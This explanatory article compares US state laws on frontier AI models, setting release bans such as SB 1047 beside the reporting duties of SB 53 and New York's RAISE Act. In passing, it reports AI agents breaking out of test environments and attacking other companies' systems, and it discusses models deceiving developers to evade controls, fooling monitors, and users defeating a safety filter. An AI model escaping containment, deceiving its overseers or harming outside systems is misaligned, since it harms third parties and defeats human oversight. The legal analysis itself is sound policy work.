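# Banning the release of dangerous AI models versus requiring developers to report their risks

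## What each kind of law requires

Lawmakers in the United States have tried two main ways to regulate AI models that might help cause a catastrophe. A release ban prohibits releasing a model whose risk exceeds a legal standard. A reporting duty requires the developer, the company that trained the model, to publish or file a risk assessment, but lets the developer decide whether to release the model. California's legislature passed a release ban in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted one in December 2025 and repealed it three months later. Both states have since settled on reporting duties. Bills and official recommendations also contain approval requirements, which hold a model back until a public authority has tested or cleared it, and emergency orders, which let a government or court stop a particular model.

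Suppose a large developer has trained a model and is about to put it on sale. In the developer's tests, volunteers with no biology training got considerably further in planning a biological weapon with the model's help than volunteers who had only a search engine. The result is not conclusive, because producing a pathogen takes much more than a written plan, and the developer's planned safeguards may block most of the dangerous answers.

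Under a release ban, the developer must judge whether the risk is still unreasonable with the safeguards in place. If it is, the developer may not release the model, though it can strengthen the safeguards, test again and release later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, took this form. So did the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Neither required government approval before release. A state attorney general who thought the developer had misjudged the risk would have had to sue, and could have sought an injunction.

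Under a reporting duty, the developer can release the same model with the same test result, provided that it discloses the result. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or at the time of release. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer cannot present an alarming test result as reassuring. Release can still be unlawful if it violates the developer's own safety framework. A large developer must write a framework describing how it measures and handles catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. If the framework commits the company to hold back a model like this one, releasing it anyway can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company chooses that commitment and can change it, as long as it publishes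 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Under an approval requirement, a developer would send its evidence to a public authority and wait for approval before releasing the model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to this. According to the magazine Reason, it would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about their frontier models before release. A New York rule looks similar but doesn't require evidence about the model. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer would file the same form whether its biological results were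 alarming or harmless.

If the only rule is a power to issue emergency orders, the test result triggers nothing by itself, and the developer may go ahead unless an official finds that the danger is close and issues an order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. It is doubtful that a worrying test with novices would meet that standard, though evidence that a group was already using the model to make a weapon probably would. The bill also imposes reporting duties, so the Secretary might well learn of the test from the developer's report.

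### The four forms compared

Three questions separate these forms of law.

| Form | Is release ever unlawful because of the risk? | Who judges the risk first? | Does the state act before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk exceeds the legal standard | The developer | Usually after, by suing |
| Reporting duty | No, unless the developer's own safety framework rules it out | The developer | After, over a missing or false report or a broken framework |
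| Approval requirement | Yes, until the authority has tested or cleared the model | A public authority | Before |
| Emergency order | Only while an order is in force | The developer, until an official or court steps in | Either, depending on when the danger appears |

A release ban and a reporting duty require much the same work from a developer before release. Under either law, the developer tests the model and judges the result itself, even though the word "ban" suggests that an official decides. The laws differ only in what they require when the result is bad.

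The last column is a simplification. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also restricted what a developer could do with a dangerous model inside the company, so the developer could have been sued before any customer had access. An order under the FRONTIER Act could also apply to a model still in training.

### Terms that decide what a law covers

SB 1047, SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all require a frontier model to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. SB 53 adds that it must be a foundation model, which means one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A very large model that only forecast the weather would not qualify. Computing used in later rounds of training counts towards the total. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act also had a cost test, generally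 $100 million of computing, which New York dropped when it amended its law.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger. Critics of SB 1047 argued that its threshold could become obsolete, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold but requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of covered models.

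The heavier duties also depend on the company's size. In SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act would instead set thresholds of more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both totaled over three years. That would include a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which a test of revenue alone can miss.

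Release, which the statutes call deployment, means making the model available to people outside the developer. In SB 53 this includes letting others copy or modify the model, but not giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, such as having it write code or carry out research. Under SB 53, the developer in the example could therefore use its model internally without publishing anything about it. It would have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The two bans were stricter and forbade internal use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with exceptions for purposes such as training and evaluation.

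Catastrophic risk has a long definition in SB 53, and New York copied it. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
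- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere does not count. In the example, there would be no catastrophic risk in the legal sense if the volunteers had only found information available in any library faster, but there might be if the model had guided them past the steps where novices usually fail. The definition specifies how large the harm must be, but SB 53 does not specify how probable it must be for the risk to be material, whether one in a hundred or one in a million.

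The release bans used a different term, critical harm. In the first RAISE Act it meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, again from listed causes. In SB 1047 it meant an unspecified number of "mass casualties" or, for some kinds of event, $500 million in damage.

In its safety framework, the developer settles much of what SB 53 leaves open. It chooses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become worrying and describes what it does when a model reaches them. Gluck points out that neither California's law nor New York's explicitly requires any particular test. The developer in the example would have run its trial with volunteers because its own framework required one, or because it wanted to know the result.

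### Rules before harm and liability after it

All four forms apply before anyone is hurt. Liability applies after someone is harmed, when a court decides whether the developer must pay. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its AI agents had carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

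If liability were the only law, the developer with the biological result could release its model without disclosing that result. The prospect of a lawsuit might make it careful, but a court could only order the company to pay damages after the harm has occurred, and the damages from a catastrophe may exceed what the company can pay.

SB 1047 mixed the two approaches. It set duties that applied before release, but reserved its main penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and it let the attorney general seek damages. The Carnegie Endowment says several later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. But SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so a developer that has published an honest report can still be sued over what its model later does.

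### Timeline

California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's first RAISE Act included a ban, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that it be changed to this approach. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, so the ban was in force for about a week at most before an amendment removed it. The latest proposals would instead give governments the power to stop a model.

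- **29 September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047 and its release ban, a date that appears in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the country.
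- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act with a release ban in it.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amendment that removes the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out.
- **July 2026:** Illinois enacts SB 315, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as based on the California and New York laws.
- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act in Congress.
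- **18 November 2026:** Newsom releases recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

The recommendations are not binding, and California has no such shutdown power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

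## Bans that developers must apply to themselves

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act each had one sentence that banned developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous. Most of the other duties covered how developers should test and secure their models, and so find out whether the ban applied. Developers decided for themselves whether it did, and an attorney general who disagreed had to sue.

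### The two texts compared

Under SB 1047, a developer could not offer a model to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model, or a modified copy of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Neither text specifies how likely the harm must be before the risk becomes unreasonable.

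| | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models |
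| Forbidden act | Release, and internal use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance | The same |
| Critical harm | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by a model under limited supervision; other harms of comparable severity | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from such a weapon or from crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention |
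| Safeguards before release | Cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, a written safety protocol, a risk assessment, and reasonable care to add suitable safeguards | A published safety protocol, records of tests, and "appropriate safeguards" |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| What the attorney general could seek before harm | An injunction; a penalty only if the violation was an imminent risk or threat to public safety | An injunction and a penalty |
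| What the attorney general could seek after harm | An injunction, a penalty, damages and punitive damages | An injunction and a penalty |

Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model by exposing it to more data. SB 1047 also counted a company that did this on a very large scale as a developer. New York's RAISE Act extended to distillation, in which a company uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The act covered a model distilled from a frontier model when producing it took more than $5 million of computing, so its ban could reach some fairly small models.

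SB 1047 applied earlier in a model's life than the RAISE Act, whose duties began only before deployment. Under SB 1047, the developer had to have its cybersecurity, shutdown capability and safety protocol in place before training began, presumably because someone could steal the model before its release. Before release, the developer also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, to the model.

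Some descriptions of the first RAISE Act overstate how strict it was. Cooley lists a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections among the Act's requirements, but the version Hochul signed has neither.

### No approval step

SB 1047 required the developer to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the critical harms that the model might cause and the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer could send it up to 30 days after the model first went into use, so it was not an application for permission.

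The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve new definitions of the models covered. Neither the board nor the agency it worked with would have had the power to clear or reject a particular model. Earlier drafts gave more work to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' certifications and safety protocols. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed because critics worried about institutional overhead.

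The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, argued that modest requirements suited a technology at such an early stage. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Representative Zoe Lofgren that the bill avoided "licensing or pre-clearance", an approach he considered overly invasive. He added that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended it.

New York's act gave the state even less information. A developer had to send a redacted safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and show them a fuller copy if they asked. The developer kept the test results in its own files and had to retain them while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

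### One model under the New York ban

In the earlier example, a developer's volunteers got much further in planning a biological weapon with the model's help than with a search engine. Suppose this is a large developer under the first RAISE Act and it wants to release the model in New York.

The developer first needs a safety protocol that describes its tests in detail. Besides testing the model as customers will see it, the developer must examine whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, or combine it with other software in a way that raises the risk. It publishes the protocol and runs the tests, including the trial with volunteers.

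The developer then has to decide whether the act counts the harm it fears. An engineered disease that killed 100 people would meet the threshold. But a person would have released that disease, and the act attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm. The word "probable" would give the developer its best argument. Biological attacks are rare, so its lawyers could say that an attack was possible but never probable, however much easier the model made it. If a judge accepted that, the ban would hardly apply to misuse by terrorists, one of its sponsors' main worries.

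Suppose the developer's lawyers don't want to rely on that argument. The developer adds a filter to block dangerous requests, but its testers still get past it once in every few hundred attempts. The managers conclude that the remaining risk is reasonable, write down why, and release the model without needing anyone's permission.

Two months later, a user publishes a method that defeats the filter nearly every time. The act treated a critical failure of a technical control as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer therefore has 72 hours to report the failure. The attorney general reads the report, asks for the full protocol and sues, claiming that the release created an unreasonable risk and that the safeguards were not appropriate.

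The attorney general can bring this lawsuit even if nobody has been hurt, and can ask for a civil penalty and an order that stops the developer from offering the model. Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own records. The developer would point to the trial and the filter as signs of care, while the attorney general would use the same records to show that the company knew the filter didn't block everything. The judge might find the original decision to release the model reasonable, or might order the developer to withdraw the model until it had repaired the filter. By then the public would have had the model for months, and if the developer had let people download it, an order would do little about the copies.

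### Newsom's veto

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the California Senate passed the final version of SB 1047 by 29 votes to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He objected to how the bill selected models for regulation. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

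Before the veto, Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill deliberately focused on the largest models because they had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. He also pointed out that the bill referred developers to industry best practice and federal guidance, so its requirements could change with the technology.

Newsom's argument about size is not a strong argument against a ban. If small models can also be dangerous, a legislature can extend the law to them, and exempting large models does not reduce that danger. He later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. In his veto message, Newsom did not discuss the ban on release. He described the bill as a requirement for "certain safeguards and policies", so the veto doesn't show whether he would have accepted a ban that covered different models.

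Newsom later returned to other parts of the bill he had vetoed. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety laws. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, the order covered an emergency "kill switch", outside safety evaluators and independent verification of safety frameworks. The bill had included a shutdown capability and outside audits. The measures CalMatters listed did not include a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

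### The campaign against SB 1047

Newsom's reasons were milder than those of the bill's other opponents. The most detailed objections came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, which wrote to Wiener on 2 August. Wiener amended the bill about two weeks later, and some of the firm's complaints no longer applied to the final text.

**Startups.** Wiener argued that the cost thresholds would exempt most startups. The firm replied that many young AI companies had already raised more than $100 million, and that the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so the law would soon cover many of them. It also warned that the law would cover small companies that modified someone else's model. The August amendments mostly resolved this last concern. According to Calvin, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning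 would have had no duties as a developer, and no agency could have lowered that figure.

The firm's claim that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold was misleading, because it counted all the computing used to make those models. The threshold applied only to computing spent on fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* reports. Wiener called the claim "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim came from a clause requiring developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that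 perjury has to be wilful, but thought officers would still be afraid to sign such imprecise statements about risk, or would list every imaginable danger to protect themselves. Wiener removed the clause in August.

A developer that publishes an open-source model for anyone to download cannot control what people do with it afterwards. An *Open Letter* urging a veto said that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. On the shutdown requirement, Wiener replied that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it still controlled. Calvin added that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker.

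These replies do not address the ban itself. SB 1047 required developers to consider the risk from modified copies, and its definition of modification included removing safeguards. A company that sold access to its model over the internet could rely on filters to reduce the risk, but one that published its model had to assume that strangers would remove them. The bill would therefore have made it much harder to justify open release of a model with dangerous abilities, though it did not forbid it. Someone who fears such models may think this was right, since nobody can recall a published model, but it was still a real drawback that the sponsors played down.

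**Evidence of danger.** In a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named weapons of mass destruction as a possible threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Both described the evidence of mid-2024 fairly. The developers had identified a danger, but no model had yet caused a catastrophe, and Lofgren and Wiener disagreed about whether to legislate before one did.

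**Companies leaving California.** Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers would move to other states or withhold their products from California, and noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products in Europe. Wiener said that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong. He added that moving would not exempt developers, because the duties applied to any company doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, saying it found nothing in the bill that tied the duties to doing business in California.

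Developers disagreed about the bill. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

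### How New York dropped its ban

McKay reports in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* that State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, compared it to a seatbelt. Both houses passed the act on 12 June 2025.

The main objection in New York was vagueness. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* complained that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. That overstates the power, because the attorney general could choose whom to sue but a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Developers would still have had to decide whether to release a model without knowing how a judge would later rule, and until the first cases were decided they would have had no rulings to guide them. Wiener, who had faced the same complaint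 in California, answered that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law.

Hochul made a version of this objection in her approval memo, where she complained about a lack of specificity. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to make after the governor signs a bill. Hochul's first proposal was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to City & State (2025). In her memo, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she said that the agreed changes would require developers to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria" and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Berman and Oberfield attribute the governor's softer approach to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and others. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the result in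 its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) because companies would face similar rules in both states.

The memo's complaint does not fully explain why the ban was removed. The legislature could have made the ban more specific, for example by listing test results that would make a release unlawful. Instead, the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with reporting duties. The opening findings keep part of the old rule's idea, saying that collective safety depends in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the new article does not turn that into a ban on release.

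### Eight days in March

According to the dates in the two statutes, New York's ban was in force from 19 to 27 March 2026. The ninetieth day after Hochul signed the first act was 19 March, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, gives the same start date. The legislature had passed the amendment on 11 March but did not send it to Hochul until 20 March, the day after the ban began, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. She signed it on 27 March. One clause took effect immediately and moved the start of the RAISE Act to 1 January 2027, when the new article replaces the old one.

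No court or state office appears to have confirmed this reading. A second Digital Policy Alert entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, says that the act entered into force in March with a grace period. But the text Hochul signed in December contains no grace period, and the entry describes duties that come from the amendment. The question matters little in practice because developers had known since December that the ban would disappear, and eight days would have given the attorney general very little time to learn of a dangerous release and prepare a case.

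### What the bans would have added to negligence law

A person injured by a company can already sue it for negligence, but has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about how far the bill went beyond existing negligence law.

Calvin thought the bill stayed close to existing law. In August Wiener had replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", which Calvin called the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The bill also had a familiar rule on causation, under which a developer was not responsible for harm that an attacker could have done just as easily without the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized most of the required safeguards and policies as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following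 it.

Andreessen Horowitz, writing before those amendments, said that the bill's remedies established liability "well beyond existing tort law". One of its reasons was that contracts between software companies and their customers usually prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. This argument is weak for catastrophes, because the victims of an engineered disease would have signed no contract with the developer and would lose more than money. The firm's stronger argument was that the attorney general could seek penalties and have a model shut down. The Transparency Coalition, a group that wanted a stronger bill, also saw something new in the original version, which it praised in Tech Policy Press for establishing a duty of care in the AI industry for the first time. It complained that the technology lobby had since weakened the bill.

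Calvin is mostly right about the standard of conduct. A developer that tested its model seriously, added good safeguards and released it only when the remaining risk was small would probably have satisfied both negligence law and the bans. However, SB 1047 required reasonable care in adding safeguards, while its ban depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed. A careful developer that misjudged the risk might therefore have broken the ban.

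The larger change was in who could sue and when. The developer in the example could not lose a negligence case until its model had contributed to an injury, and the injured people would have had to bring the case themselves. Under either ban, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction as soon as the model was on sale. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so getting one would not have been easy. But the bans would have made the release itself the wrongful act, even if no one had yet been injured.

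The RAISE Act's penalties did not depend on an injury or an imminent threat, so it went further than SB 1047 before harm occurred. SB 1047 did more once harm had occurred, by letting the attorney general claim damages, cancelling contract terms that shifted liability to customers, and allowing courts to look past corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying. Neither bill took away anyone's right to sue for negligence, and the test records that both required could have become evidence in such lawsuits.

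## Laws that require a published or filed risk assessment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly requires large developers to write documents, some for the public and some for the state. It has no ban like SB 1047's on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the month the bill became law, called the document requirements a "very light-touch approach" and pointed out that the bill set no particular standards for the documents.

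Suppose that the developer in the earlier example, with its worrying biological trial, now has to comply with SB 53.

### The safety framework

The developer must publish on its website a safety framework that applies to all its frontier models. SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, including danger thresholds, safeguards, using outside testers, protecting unreleased models from theft, and handling risks from internal use.

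The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. One company could write that three outside laboratories test every model, and another that it seldom uses outside testers, and both would have covered the subject. The committee's analysis likewise describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the framework to a state agency or have an official approve it, but anyone can read it. A biologist who thinks the thresholds are too high can criticise them publicly. The attorney general can sue if the framework is missing or incomplete, or if the developer doesn't follow it, but not because its thresholds are unwise.

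### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report includes basic information, such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

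The public now learns how much the model helped the volunteers and how often testers got past its filter.

SB 53 has no waiting period between report and release, so customers, journalists and scientists may not see the summary until the model is on sale. Customers can then decide not to buy the model, and scientists can dispute the design of the trial. The attorney general can check that the report includes the summary and that the summary is accurate. If both are true, SB 53 gives the attorney general no grounds to sue over the trial's result.

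### The summary of internal risks

The developer has probably used the model internally for some time before releasing it. Each quarter, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. In the final version, the agency must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the assessments are exempt from California's public records law. Three business groups still objected. According to the committee's analysis, they called quarterly reports unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

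SB 53 gives the agency little power to act on the internal-use summaries. It requires the agency to review incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries. The agency may forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. SB 53 also does not let the agency restrict internal use, even if a summary describes a serious danger.

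The summaries may also lack detail. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026) note that SB 53 does not specify what developers should disclose about internal use. They suggest that developers report details the law does not require, such as how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the models fool their monitors.

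### Incident reports

After release, the developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

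If a user publishes a method that defeats the filter nearly every time, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it while nobody has been hurt. The first RAISE Act would have required a report within 72 hours. Likewise, if a model broke out of a test environment and damaged another company's computers, the developer would usually have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer or the harm was part of a catastrophe. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce early evidence, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes and legislators could learn from them.

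The agency must review every incident report from a developer, and it may review reports that members of the public submit through the same system. The reports stay confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the agency must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. SB 53 does not let the agency order a developer to repair or withdraw a model.

### Redactions and false statements

The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the biological example, it could reasonably remove the list of laboratory steps on which the model helped most, because an attacker could use the list to decide what to ask. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years.

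SB 53 does not require the developer to show anyone that full text on request, so California's attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers to get it. The first RAISE Act let New York's attorney general ask for a fuller copy of the safety protocol.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which discourages them from hiding bad news. Large developers also may not make false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to any statement, so a false claim in an interview or advertisement could violate it as easily as one in a transparency report. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the law's penalty clause names only large ones.

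Employees may know what a company has redacted. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation. It also protects them if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The attorney general can pass the report to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the law gives the attorney general no way to act against the danger directly if the company has complied with SB 53.

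### Releasing a model after reporting a grave risk

SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to release a model. Section 22757.12 requires the transparency report to summarise "the results of those assessments", but sets no level of risk above which the developer must hold the model back. It also requires the developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy".

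The penalty clause of SB 53, section 22757.15, covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. It does not cover the release of a dangerous model in itself. A developer could therefore report that its model would probably help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and put the model on sale the same day. The developer might lose customers or face a lawsuit under another law, but it would violate SB 53 only if its own framework ruled out the release.

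The Legislature seems to have understood this. In its opening findings, it gave its aim as "more transparency", followed by the words about due care that New York later copied.

### When a developer's promise becomes binding

The exception is in section 22757.12, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, **comply with**, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Under the penalty clause, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a fine.

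Suppose the developer's framework promises: "We will not release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons unless testers defeat its safeguards in fewer than one in a thousand attempts." The developer's testers then defeat the safeguards once in every few hundred attempts. If the help is substantial, releasing the model violates SB 53, just as releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have violated SB 1047. The attorney general might find the SB 53 violation easier to prove, because the developer's promise includes a number, whereas SB 1047 had only the word "unreasonable".

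A promise to hold back a model binds the developer only if it is firm. If the framework only commits the developer to "consider delaying release", the developer can consider a delay, decide against it and still comply. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the company reviews safety before a release, but it doesn't require a promise to hold a model back, and companies have an obvious reason to keep their promises vague.

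A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the change and does not expressly suspend the change in the meantime. The company might therefore argue that it could drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. That argument would be risky because the transparency report due on Tuesday must cover the steps the company took under its framework, and the company would be misleading the public if it implied that the old promise still applied.

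A developer that clearly violates its own framework may still be able to keep its model on the market. SB 53 provides only a fine for the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The attorney general would need another law to get an order against the release.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, its transparency reports and its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on such laws and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the similarity between the two states' laws more important than the differences, which they call "minor but meaningful".

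| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Agency that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
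| General power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |
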